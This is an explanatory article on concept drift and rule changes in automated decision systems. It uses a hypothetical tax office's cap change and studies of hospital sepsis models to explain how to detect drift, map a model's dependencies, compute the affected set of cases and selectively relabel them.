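# Concept drift in automated decision systems: detecting rule changes and rebuilding calibrated trust

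## What concept drift is and why a rule change is a special case

Concept drift occurs when the right decision for the same facts changes over time. The term comes from machine learning, where a program learns a relation between facts and answers from past examples and keeps applying it after the true relation has changed. *An overview of concept drift applications* (Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama) traces drift to four sources: adversaries such as fraudsters who alter their methods, people whose preferences change, populations that change, and environments too complex to model in full. The list omits changes in the law, which tax offices, benefits agencies and hospital billing departments face in most years. When a legislature lowers a cap or an agency rewrites an eligibility condition, some answers that were right become wrong on a stated date.

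An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions on cases, using a learned model, written rules, a language model or a mix of these. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly defines it as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only produce a score or summary that an officer sees before deciding, but excludes software that merely applies a clear statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Excluding such software from the study of rule changes would be a mistake, because a rule change makes a hard-coded cap outdated on the same day as a learned one.

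A hypothetical tax office uses software to decide 10,000 deduction claims a month. The software learned from several years of examiners' decisions. A claim is valid if the expense qualifies, the paperwork is in order and the amount is no more than 5,000. The software gets 2% of decisions wrong, or 200 a month.

### Three ways the data can change

Write X for the recorded facts of a case (amount, type of expense, documents, claimant's occupation) and Y for the right decision, which may differ from the one the system gives. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of facts and right decision turns up. It factors in two ways:

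P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), the mix of incoming cases, while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose employees file 90% of the office's claims and the self-employed file 10%, and the system errs on 1% of employees' claims and 11% of self-employed people's claims. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Then a new reporting duty brings in many small traders, and the self-employed share of claims rises to 40%. Every old decision that was right would still be right today, but the error rate rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%.

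*Label shift* is a change in P(Y), how common each outcome is, while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, after a rumour that the office has stopped checking, the share of invalid claims might rise from 10% to 20%, while the new invalid claims look just like the old ones.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). When the cap falls from 5,000 to 3,000, the same well-documented claim for 4,000 goes from valid to invalid.

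These categories overlap more than their definitions imply. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia outbreak: the disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a patient with a cough is now much more likely to have it, so P(Y|X) has changed too. The tax office's rumour has the same effect. If 40% of invalid claims and 5% of valid ones give a suspiciously round amount, a claim with a round amount has a 47% chance of being invalid before the rumour and a 67% chance after it. P(Y|X) changes in this way only when the recorded facts don't fully determine the answer. When they do, as when the amount determines whether a claim exceeds a cap, P(Y|X) is 0 or 1 and stays the same however many invalid claims arrive.

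The literature uses "concept drift" inconsistently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies the term to any change in P(X,Y). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors reserve "drift" for slow change and call an abrupt change "concept shift", while a change in P(X) is called "virtual drift" or "data drift". Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, use "drift" only for a change in P(Y|X). This narrow sense is the useful one for anyone who runs a decision system, because the remedy depends on whether P(Y|X) has changed. Methods for handling a change in the right answer often reset the model so that it forgets the old relation. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) points out that resetting is a mistake when only the case mix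 has changed, since the earlier examples may still be good.

Corrupted data can look like concept drift. If a scanner starts dropping decimal points, a claim for 45.00 arrives as one for 4,500. The observed P(X) changes and the model makes more errors, but the rule for deciding claims is the same, and a model retrained on this data learns the scanner's error. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that a monitor that only counts errors can flag this kind of corruption as real drift.

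### Speed and warning

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes a drift by its start and end points, and the distance between them is its width. An abrupt drift has width zero. In a gradual drift, the old and new relations coexist for a while, with more and more cases following the new one. This would happen if the tax office moved its branches to a new expense coding scheme one region at a time. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, add incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages without a clear boundary, and recurrent drift, in which an earlier relation comes back.

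The schedule for the cap on the US federal deduction for state and local taxes includes several of these patterns: a jump, a series of small steps, and a return to an old figure. In July 2025 the Journal of Accountancy reported that the cap had been raised from $10,000 to $40,000. According to NC State Extension's *How the New SALT Cap Affects Income Taxes*, it goes to $40,400 for 2026, rises by 1% a year through 2029, and drops back to $10,000 in 2030. While the higher cap lasts, it also depends on income. In NC State Extension's example, a household with an income of $560,000 is $60,000 over the threshold, so its cap is reduced by 30% of the excess, to $22,000. This income test disappears in 2030. A rule change can therefore alter which facts affect a decision, as well as the amount of a limit.

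Congress wrote the 2030 reversion into law about five years ahead, so it is not drift as *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines it. That definition covers only *unforeseeable* changes and excludes movement towards a known outcome, such as the warming of every summer. But a model that nobody updates will still fail in 2030, so it seems better to treat foreseeability as a property that some drifts have. Žliobaitė and colleagues take this approach, sorting changes into unpredictable, predictable and identifiable ones and listing an external source among the ways a change can become visible. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) adds that any aspect of a drift may be predictable (its start, its end, what it concerns) and that this should influence the choice of method. The inherently predictable types in that paper have some constant, such as a fixed frequency, that one might infer from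 data, but a published statute makes that unnecessary.

Rules can also change unannounced. A court may read an old provision more narrowly, or a supplier may renumber its expense codes without telling customers. Sometimes the legal department receives notice of a change but doesn't pass it on to the team that runs the software, so that team gets no warning.

### What sets a rule change apart

Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, gives the case a name, "rule-induced concept shift", and a simple formal description. Let z be everything on record about a case, and let Q_old and Q_new be the two versions of the rule, each of which assigns a right decision to every z. The affected set contains the cases on which they disagree:

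affected set = { z : Q_old(z) ≠ Q_new(z) }

If a threshold moves from 5,000 to 3,000, the old and new rules can give different results only for cases between the two figures. When both versions are executable, anyone can run them on past cases to find where the results differ before the system makes any new mistakes. Lamaakal criticizes ordinary drift methods for discarding this information by waiting for errors. The number of cases affected has little to do with the size of the edit, since changing one digit can affect a large share of cases and a page of new text may affect hardly any.

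Two difficulties remain even when the new text is available. Some revised provisions require judgement, such as whether an expense is "reasonable", so nobody can compute the affected set mechanically. Also, a deployed model only approximates the rule, and publishing Q_new does not update it. The model uses the facts available at the time of the decision, which may be fewer than the rule requires.

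A rule's effective date is the date from which it governs, which can be before or after the rule is adopted. The law that raised the American cap was enacted on 4 July 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, 2025), but the $40,000 figure covers all of tax year 2025, half of which had already passed. The yearly adjustments, by contrast, are announced before they take effect. On 9 October 2025 the IRS (2025), the American tax agency, announced 2026 amounts for more than 60 provisions, which generally apply to returns filed in 2027. Software used in 2027 will need the 2026 figures for most of those returns and older figures for late ones.

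From outside, this coexistence looks like gradual drift, because the share of cases under the new rule grows month by month. But the tax year fully determines which rule applies to each case. If the tax year is among the recorded facts, one could argue that P(Y|X) never changes. On this view, a single rule sets a cap of 5,000 for last year and 3,000 for this year, and in January the system starts receiving a kind of case it has never processed. Formally, that is covariate shift, but the standard correction for covariate shift doesn't help here. It gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and there are no old cases from the new tax year. Lipton and colleagues note more generally that adapting from old data to new can be impossible when the two do not overlap.

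### The tax office after 1 January

The hypothetical office's cap falls from 5,000 to 3,000 on 1 January, and 12% of its claims are for amounts between the two caps. Suppose first that the new cap applies to every claim the office decides from that day, but the system still uses the old cap and now gets every claim between the two wrong.

| Claims | Number a month | Errors before | Errors after |
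|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the band | 8,800 | 176 | 176 |
| Between 3,000 and 5,000 | 1,200 | 24 | 1,200 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 1,376 |

The error rate becomes 0.88 × 2% + 12%, or about 13.8%, nearly seven times the old rate. The assumption about the band slightly overstates the errors. A claim for 4,000 without receipts was invalid under the old cap too, so a system that refuses it is still right. The 13.8% is therefore an upper figure, and the true rate is close to it if nearly all claims in the band are otherwise valid.

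When claims from two tax years are mixed, the error rate depends on the share from each year. If 40% of January's claims still concern the old year, a system that applies the old cap to every claim has an error rate of 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 13.76%, or about 9.1%. Applying the new cap to every claim lowers the rate only to 0.4 × 13.76% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 6.7%, because the old-year claims are then processed under the wrong cap.

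The incoming claims may not reflect the rule change. January's amounts may look just like December's, at least until claimants hear about the lower cap and start filing for less. P(X) then changes too, a combination Khan and Sadaoui call mixed drift.

### Calibration, trust and permission

Many systems attach a probability to each decision. A system is *calibrated* if these probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the claims it gives a 90% chance of being valid turn out to be valid, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration differs from accuracy. If nine in ten claims are valid, a system that gives every claim a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. Calibration also holds only for a particular population of cases. If a model gave a claim for 4,000 a 98% chance of being valid in December, it will,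 if unchanged, give the same claim 98% in January, even though no such claim is valid under the new cap.

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its measured reliability on the cases at hand warrants. An officer who approves the claim for 4,000 without checking it relies on the system too much. An officer who redoes all 10,000 claims by hand because of the new cap may be relying on it too little, since the right answer is unchanged for 88% of them.

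Institutions express their reliance on a system through a *permission level*, which sets what the system may do without a person's approval, from no action, through advice, to deciding alone. The Canadian directive, as it stood in April 2024, bases this level on the decision's impact. The system may act without direct human involvement when the impact is low, but a human must make the final decision at the highest impact levels. It is sensible to consider how much harm a wrong decision would do, but this is separate from the current likelihood of a wrong decision, and a rule change alters only the likelihood.

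The usual evidence for how likely a system is to be wrong is its track record, which is a sample. The office's 2% came from claims under the old cap, from a particular mix of claimants, and it estimates the error rate for further claims of the same sort. The influx of self-employed claimants showed that a change of mix alone can make it misleading. After a rule change, years of good decisions on claims in the band become evidence *against* the system, because the more faithfully it learned the old cap, the more reliably it is wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) observes that research on drift detection offers robust ways of noticing a change but does not address whether the evidence behind governance decisions is still sufficient afterwards. Where the office can compute the set of affected claims, it can begin to answer that question on the day the new text appears.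 It has grounds to keep relying on the system for a claim of 800 and to stop for one of 4,000, provided that the model's handling of small claims does not also depend on the old cap, which the office would have to check.

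## Find out what a rule change breaks in a predictive model

To know whether small claims are still safe to automate, the tax office has to find every place where the old cap entered its model. One input might be the claimed amount as a share of the cap. When someone updates the cap in the software, a claim for 800 goes from 16% of the cap to 27%, and the model may refuse it even though the right answer hasn't changed.

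A rule change can break a predictive model in three ways. It can redefine the target (what the model predicts), so that the labels (the correct answers recorded for past cases) become wrong. It can recode the inputs, so that a feature the model learned to use loses its meaning. It can also change how people behave, which changes the mix of cases, often some time later.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) also sorts changes by their source, and uses an invented example to show why the source matters. A sepsis model fails at a hospital, and its owners reweight the training data to match the new patients. This doesn't help, because the hospital uses different monitoring equipment and the measurements themselves need correcting. The paper groups redefinition and recoding together as "definition-level shifts". It seems better to separate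 them, since a redefinition makes the labels invalid, while a recoding can spoil the inputs and leave every label valid.

### A new definition of the target

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals and concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Researchers usually label past cases by applying published criteria to patient records, and these criteria change. The 2016 Sepsis-3 definition replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score called SOFA. In October 2025 a revised score, SOFA-2, changed the components for all six organ systems, according to *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*.

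*A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* applied several criteria to the same patients. It counted 319 sepsis cases under the old inflammation criteria, 269 under SOFA and 249 under SOFA-2. Only 232 patients met both the inflammation criteria and SOFA, so switching to SOFA removes the sepsis label from 87 patients and adds it to 37 others. The switch therefore changes 124 labels, although the total falls by only 50. All the SOFA-2 cases were also SOFA cases, so moving from SOFA to SOFA-2 changes only 20 labels in this group.

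A redefinition also makes old accuracy figures hard to compare with new ones. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model on 198,494 patient encounters under three definitions of sepsis, and its performance varied substantially. A model's measured accuracy can therefore change when a hospital switches definitions, even if its output stays identical. In the tax office, every past approval of a claim for 4,000 is now a wrong training example, and the office must relabel it before retraining.

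### New codes for the inputs

American hospitals record diagnoses in the codes of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In October 2015 they moved from its ninth revision to its tenth, so the same illnesses were recorded under new codes. If a model attaches a weight to each code, it has no weights for the new codes, and its weights for the retired codes have no effect because those codes no longer appear. Two papers from 2026 confirm that the problem persists in software that assigns the codes. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) notes that models trained for one ICD version do not transfer to others, with a move to ICD-11 still ahead. Wang (2026), in *Laya-IsoToken*, describes per-code weights as unusable after a change of catalogue.

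Translation tables solve only part of this. Wang reports that the official American mappings link a single old code to as many as 453 new ones. Grouping codes into broad categories doesn't remove the break either. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that the recorded frequency of some categories rose or fell by 20% or more at the switch to the new codes. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) reports that about one category in six changed that much.

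A rule change can damage only a small part of a model's data. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found little effect in seven of eight categories of mental illness. In the eighth, psychotic disorders other than schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, recorded diagnoses fell without a real fall in illness. The paper also warns more generally that the search terms in the tools clinicians use to look up diagnoses can change how often a diagnosis is recorded, enough to look like a change in prevalence. A model can therefore depend on the design of those tools as well as on the coding rules.

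### Two sepsis models across the switch to ICD-10

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, measured how much the switch could reduce a model's performance. The study, a technical supplement to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, examined how well two commercial sepsis predictors would perform over time, one from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, and one from Dascena. Neither model is public, so the researchers built their own from the vendors' known inputs. Dascena's model used six vital signs and the patient's age. Epic's used more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication orders and diagnoses of chronic illness based on ICD codes.

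For each set of inputs, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes hourly measurements in sequence. The data covered about 50,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each model received 24 hours of patient data, ending six hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, before a randomly chosen time. The researchers trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on unseen patients from the same years and from three later periods. They applied Sepsis-3 to all the years, so the written definition of the target stayed fixed.

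They reported the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of septic patients that a model flags against the share of other patients that it flags wrongly, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient gets a higher score (S₊) than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis (S₋), with ties counting half:

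AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged.

| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's, RNN | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 | 0.204 |
| Epic's, logistic | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.080 |
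| Dascena's, RNN | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 | 0.016 |
| Dascena's, logistic | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 | 0.047 |
| Epic's without ICD codes, RNN | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.045 |
| Epic's without ICD codes, logistic | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 | 0.082 |

The models with Epic's inputs lost 0.08 to 0.20 in AUC, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 for the models with Dascena's more stable inputs. The RNN with Epic's inputs ended barely better than chance. To find the cause, the researchers removed the inputs that relied on ICD codes, which covered nine conditions such as diabetes and hypertension, and retrained with all other settings the same. The RNN's AUC in the last period rose from 0.525 to 0.671.

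Yang and colleagues conclude that the change of codes was a major cause of the degradation. This is convincing for the RNN but not for the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 whether or not it used the codes, so something else must have caused its decline. The three-year periods also obscure the timing, since the 2014–2016 group mixes patients from before and after October 2015.

When the researchers instead mixed all the years and split the patients at random, the RNN with Epic's inputs scored 0.787. A buyer who saw only that figure would have had no warning of the later score of 0.525. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, confirmed on several other medical datasets that random splits across years overstate how well a model will perform once deployed.

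These models were reconstructions, so the losses do not measure Epic's or Dascena's products. The researchers couldn't find every Epic input or the exact code mappings, and they did not allow for retraining that a hospital might do. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found a milder decline in sepsis models trained on 2008–2010 data and applied to 2017–2019 data. In 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance. The RNN's collapse is probably closer to the worst outcomes than to a typical one.

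### Changes in behaviour

After the American Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, records of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and records of sepsis on admission rose 3.8-fold, effectively overnight. Finlayson and colleagues take these figures from a study of 2000 to 2010, which also found that reported mortality among these patients fell, as expected if hospitals had begun to record milder cases. People can therefore respond to a rule at once when they have had notice and a reason to prepare.

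Such a surge matters for any model whose target comes from billing. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic developed its original sepsis model on cases billed as sepsis. A new payment rule can change those labels even if doctors still define sepsis the same way.

Clinical habits can do the same. Sepsis-3 treats an infection as suspected when clinicians order both antibiotics and cultures. Yang and colleagues found that clinicians in the Boston data gradually took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Clinicians they interviewed thought the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its patients and, with them, its practice. A model's alerts can also prompt the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

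At the tax office, claimants with 4,000 of expenses may learn to claim 2,999, or to split the sum between spouses. Even a system that applies the new cap perfectly would then receive many claims just below 3,000, a pattern absent from its training data.

The best-known shutdown of a sepsis model followed a change in patients rather than a rule change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic Sepsis Model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter whose authors include the chair of the committee responsible, attributes the shutdown to spurious alerts and explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

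Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were sicker on average because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the researchers did not measure accuracy, so the increase doesn't show how much more often the alerts were wrong.

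The deactivation was temporary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan was using the original model for live alerts until a second version replaced it. Across four health systems, the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. More than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025.

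### Dependence on how people record data

The original Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, and an antibiotic order often means that a clinician already suspects infection. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when given only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. The newer version is less affected. Its AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the comparison to the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis.

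Records of staff activity can be strong predictors. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that used only administrative and care-team activity data from about 42.9 million hospitalizations. Even without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. A change in staffing or paperwork could disrupt such a model even if the patients stayed the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this a "clinical presence shift". Patients and their outcomes follow the same pattern, but staff change what they measure and when, so the relation between the recorded facts and the outcome changes. Similarly, if the tax office stops asking for receipts on small claims, a missing receipt is no longer the same warning sign.

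In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested whether features recording when and how often staff took measurements improve predictions at other hospitals. Pike trained models with and without these timing features on 7,762 intensive-care patients from one hospital. The features reduced log loss, an error measure that penalises confident wrong probabilities, by 0.0056 for later patients at the same hospital, but gave no clear benefit at 204 other hospitals. Summaries of how patients' measurements changed over time helped in both settings. The timing features did help elsewhere when the training data came from many hospitals, so their usefulness depends on the measurement habits reflected in the training data.

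*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021), an older study from Michigan, supports this emphasis on recording. When a model for predicting hospital infections went into live use, its AUC fell from 0.778 to 0.767. The study traced the drop mainly to differences between the research database and the live data feed, and less to changes in patients and care.

### How an overall figure hides a collapse

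Suppose that 100 of the tax office's 10,000 monthly claims concern home offices, and that the system normally gets two of these wrong. A new definition of "home office" raises the number of errors on these claims to 60. The overall error rate goes from 2% to 2.6%, which looks like an ordinary bad month. If a better scanner cuts the errors on all other claims from 198 to 140 in the same month, the overall rate is exactly 2% again, even though most home-office claimants get a wrong decision.

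An overall rate can hide a large change in a small group because it weights each group by its size. In Wang's experiments, a model trained on ICD-9 records used the published descriptions of ICD-10 codes to assign them. The experiments measured performance with F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. Adding selected official mappings raised the F1 for surgical procedure codes from 3% to nearly 15%, but the overall F1 rose only from 32.2% to 32.8%. A fall of the same size in the surgical F1 would have been just as hard to see in the overall score.

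The way an evaluation weights patients can change whether a feature appears to harm predictions. When Pike counted every patient equally, the timing features made no clear difference at the other hospitals. When Pike counted every hospital equally, they made predictions slightly but measurably worse. An AUC can similarly hide poor predictions for a small group, because it pools pairs of patients from every group and a small group contributes few of them.

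### Making the dependency list

A dependency list records what must stay the same for a model's past performance to remain good evidence. The office can draw it up before any particular change is in view:

1. Write down the target's definition, its version and the records that supplied the training labels. Include any staff action on which a label relies, such as ordering a culture.
2. List every input under the identifier that the database uses, with its code system and unit. In the Boston data, heart rate appears under two item numbers and temperature under six, so an entry that just reads "temperature" is too vague to check. For a language model, add the version of the law in any text it consults.
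3. Find the thresholds in written rules, in calculated inputs and in the score that triggers an action. The score at which Epic's newer model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems, so a threshold that works at one site may fail at another.
4. Note what each entry assumes about people's behaviour, and who would gain by changing it.
5. Measure the reliance. Remove a group of inputs, retrain and test on later cases, as Yang and colleagues did, and report the results for each group of cases separately.
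6. Name the person who will hear of a change to each entry. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that routine IT procedures flag every institution-wide change upstream of a predictive model.

Part of the tax office's list might look like this:

| Dependency | Where it enters | Who can change it | Claims at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5,000 | Training labels | Legislature | Between the old and new caps |
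| Cap of 5,000 | "Share of cap" input | Legislature, then the software team | Possibly all |
| Home-office expense code | Input | Software supplier | Home-office claims |
| Missing receipt | Input | The office itself | Claims without receipts |
| Score needed for automatic approval | Action after the prediction | The office itself | Claims that score near it |

The cap needs two rows because it affects the model in two ways. Before exempting the claim for 800 from extra checks, the office can recalculate the "share of cap" input for December's small claims, rerun the model on them, and see whether any decision changes.

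## Prepare for an announced change before it takes effect

The office reran December claims to check its "share of cap" input, and it can use the same claims to find which decisions the new cap will change. If the legislature published the cap in October, the office has until 1 January to do this. Errors would otherwise surface slowly, because the outdated system approves claims that are too large, and people who receive too much have little reason to appeal. Once the new cap applies to every claim, the system makes 1,176 extra mistakes a month. If the office discovers the problem through an audit three months later, it will have wrongly approved about 3,500 claims that it could have identified by their amounts.

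A quick alarm would limit the damage, but as Lamaakal points out, detecting a change does not identify which past examples have become wrong. The office can work that out in advance from the published text. The steps, in order, are to watch for new texts, record their dates, compare the old and new versions, compute the affected set, relabel past cases, write tests around each changed threshold, and schedule the switch.

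### Watch the sources and record the dates

The provision that changes a decision may lie outside the main statute, so someone who monitors only that statute can miss it. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program that applies Korea's definition of a small or medium enterprise, and compared its results with the status that 1,677 listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. The definition is spread over a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and its addenda, which govern the transition from one text to the next. A reform replaced the size test in 2015, but one addendum let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. Including this addendum in the program raised its agreement with the disclosures for 2015–2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%.

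Each rule also needs more than one date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends keeping legal records like a bitemporal database, which stores both the date a provision applied to an act and the version in force when someone evaluated that act. Without both, the office can no longer explain a decision it made in January if the legislature corrects the rule in February.

The newest text on the day of a decision may not be the one that applies. The IRS publishes the inflation-adjusted amounts for each tax year in the preceding autumn, so in December the newest document covers the following year. Using the previous year's law also causes errors. On 2,000 synthetic American returns, Bae found that it changed the tax by at least 1% in 49.7% of cases. Korea raised some of its revenue ceilings in September 2025, but none of 44 firms between the old and new ceilings gained the associated status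 in their next report, because the earlier rule had already fixed their status for the period.

The tax office's record for the new cap might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new text | "No more than 5,000"; "no more than 3,000" |
| Published | 15 October |
| In force from | 1 January |
| Cases it governs | Claims for the new tax year, whenever the office decides them |
| Transition | Late claims for earlier years keep the cap of 5,000 |
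| End date | None |
| Source and person responsible | Official gazette; head of deductions |

### Compare the versions and compute the affected set

A few governments have begun to write legislation in a form that software can run. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists programmes in New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia but finds most of this work still at the pilot stage, so the office will probably have to write its own executable version. Call the old rule Qₜ and the new one Qₜ₊₁:

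Qₜ = expense qualifies AND paperwork in order AND amount ≤ 5,000

Qₜ₊₁ = expense qualifies AND paperwork in order AND amount ≤ 3,000

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) compares two versions of a computer-access policy by searching for cases that satisfy either of two formulas. The same formulas work for tax rules:

valid before, invalid after: Qₜ AND NOT Qₜ₊₁

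invalid before, valid after: NOT Qₜ AND Qₜ₊₁

A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, either finds such a case or proves that none exists. If neither formula has a solution, the two versions always give the same result. *Cedar* (2024) describes a policy language with an analyser of this kind. In the paper's example, the analyser returns a request that the old policies allow and the new ones refuse. An intern can no longer retrieve his own lists, because the edit omitted the condition that would have limited it to the creation of new lists.

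For the tax office, the solutions to the first formula are all otherwise valid claims above 3,000 and up to 5,000. The second formula has no solutions, since lowering a cap can't make an invalid claim valid. The office therefore knows that its outdated system will make new mistakes only by approving claims it should refuse.

Comparing the wording or structure of two versions of a rule is a poor substitute for comparing their decisions on the same cases. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical rules, and found that even versions with closely matching structures disagreed on many cases.

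The solver describes the affected cases but doesn't count them. To count them, the office runs both rules on its stored cases and lists those on which Qₜ and Qₜ₊₁ disagree. For December, these are the 1,200 claims between the two caps, assuming all are otherwise valid. A full year of past claims contains 14,400 such claims. The office can list them by claim number before 1 January and use the same condition to identify affected new claims as they arrive. If January also has 1,200 claims between the caps, but 40% of them still concern the old tax year, the change affects only 720.

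The count also helps with staffing. If the new software isn't ready and an examiner needs ten minutes for each claim, deciding all 1,200 by hand takes 200 hours a month.

### Relabel past cases

Provenance, a record of which conditions produced each label, matters because changing a condition doesn't always change the outcome. For example, a past claim for 4,000 without receipts is invalid whatever the cap, because it had to meet every condition, including having receipts.

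Lamaakal generalizes this reasoning to rules built from AND, OR and NOT. One false condition makes an AND false, and one true condition makes an OR true. If that condition stays the same under the new rule, edits to the rest of that AND or OR have no effect. The method traces every path by which each edit could affect the final decision. If an unchanged condition blocks all the paths, the old label is still right. But if the new law also drops the requirement for receipts, a missing receipt can no longer block the effect of other edits.

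This sorts past cases into three groups:

| Past claim | Group | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 800, with receipts | Unaffected | Stays valid |
| 4,000, without receipts | Unaffected | Stays invalid |
| 4,000, with receipts | Automatically relabelled | Changes from valid to invalid |
| 2,500 for travel, if the new law also requires costs to be "reasonable" | Ambiguous | An examiner decides, or the claim leaves the training data |

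Past claims are easy to relabel when the cap falls, because the office needs only the amount and the old decision. If the cap rose to 7,000 instead, past claims for 6,000 could become valid, but the examiners may have refused them on the amount alone without looking at the receipts. The office would then lack the facts to relabel them.

Lamaakal proves that if every case certified as unaffected is in fact unaffected, running the new rule on the remaining cases identifies exactly the affected cases. Rerunning too many cases only takes extra time. The guarantee holds only if the comparison of the two rules is complete, the provenance is complete, and uncertain cases are never treated as unaffected.

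### How well selective relabelling works

Lamaakal tested the method on RuleShift-Bench, a benchmark that adds changing rules to four existing datasets: 6.4 million synthetic mobile payments, 299,285 census records, 2.5 million network connections and 169,343 scientific papers linked by citations. Each dataset has a starting rule and seven kinds of revision. A revision can move a threshold, add a condition, remove a condition, swap "and" with "or", change a relation between records, return to an earlier rule, or combine a rule change with a change in the data.

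These are averages over the first five kinds of revision, those that change only the rule and do not return to an earlier one:

| Method | Accuracy | Affected records found | Records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model unchanged | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Wait for a drift detector, then retrain | 87.6% | 66.0% | 28.4% | 441 s |
| Recheck the model's least certain cases | 90.1% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 226 s |
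| Select by provenance, then update the model | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |

The provenance method came within half a percentage point of full relabelling in less than a fifth of the time. Using the drift detector meant reprocessing almost twice as many records, but it found only two-thirds of the affected ones, which supports using the published text. Provenance accounted for only part of the time saved. Selecting records by provenance and then retraining the model from scratch took 515 seconds, and the rest of the saving came from updating the model instead of rebuilding it.

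These rules were artificial and, in this comparison, a computer could execute all of them. Real amendments contain cross-references and words that need interpretation, so a tax agency should expect lower figures.

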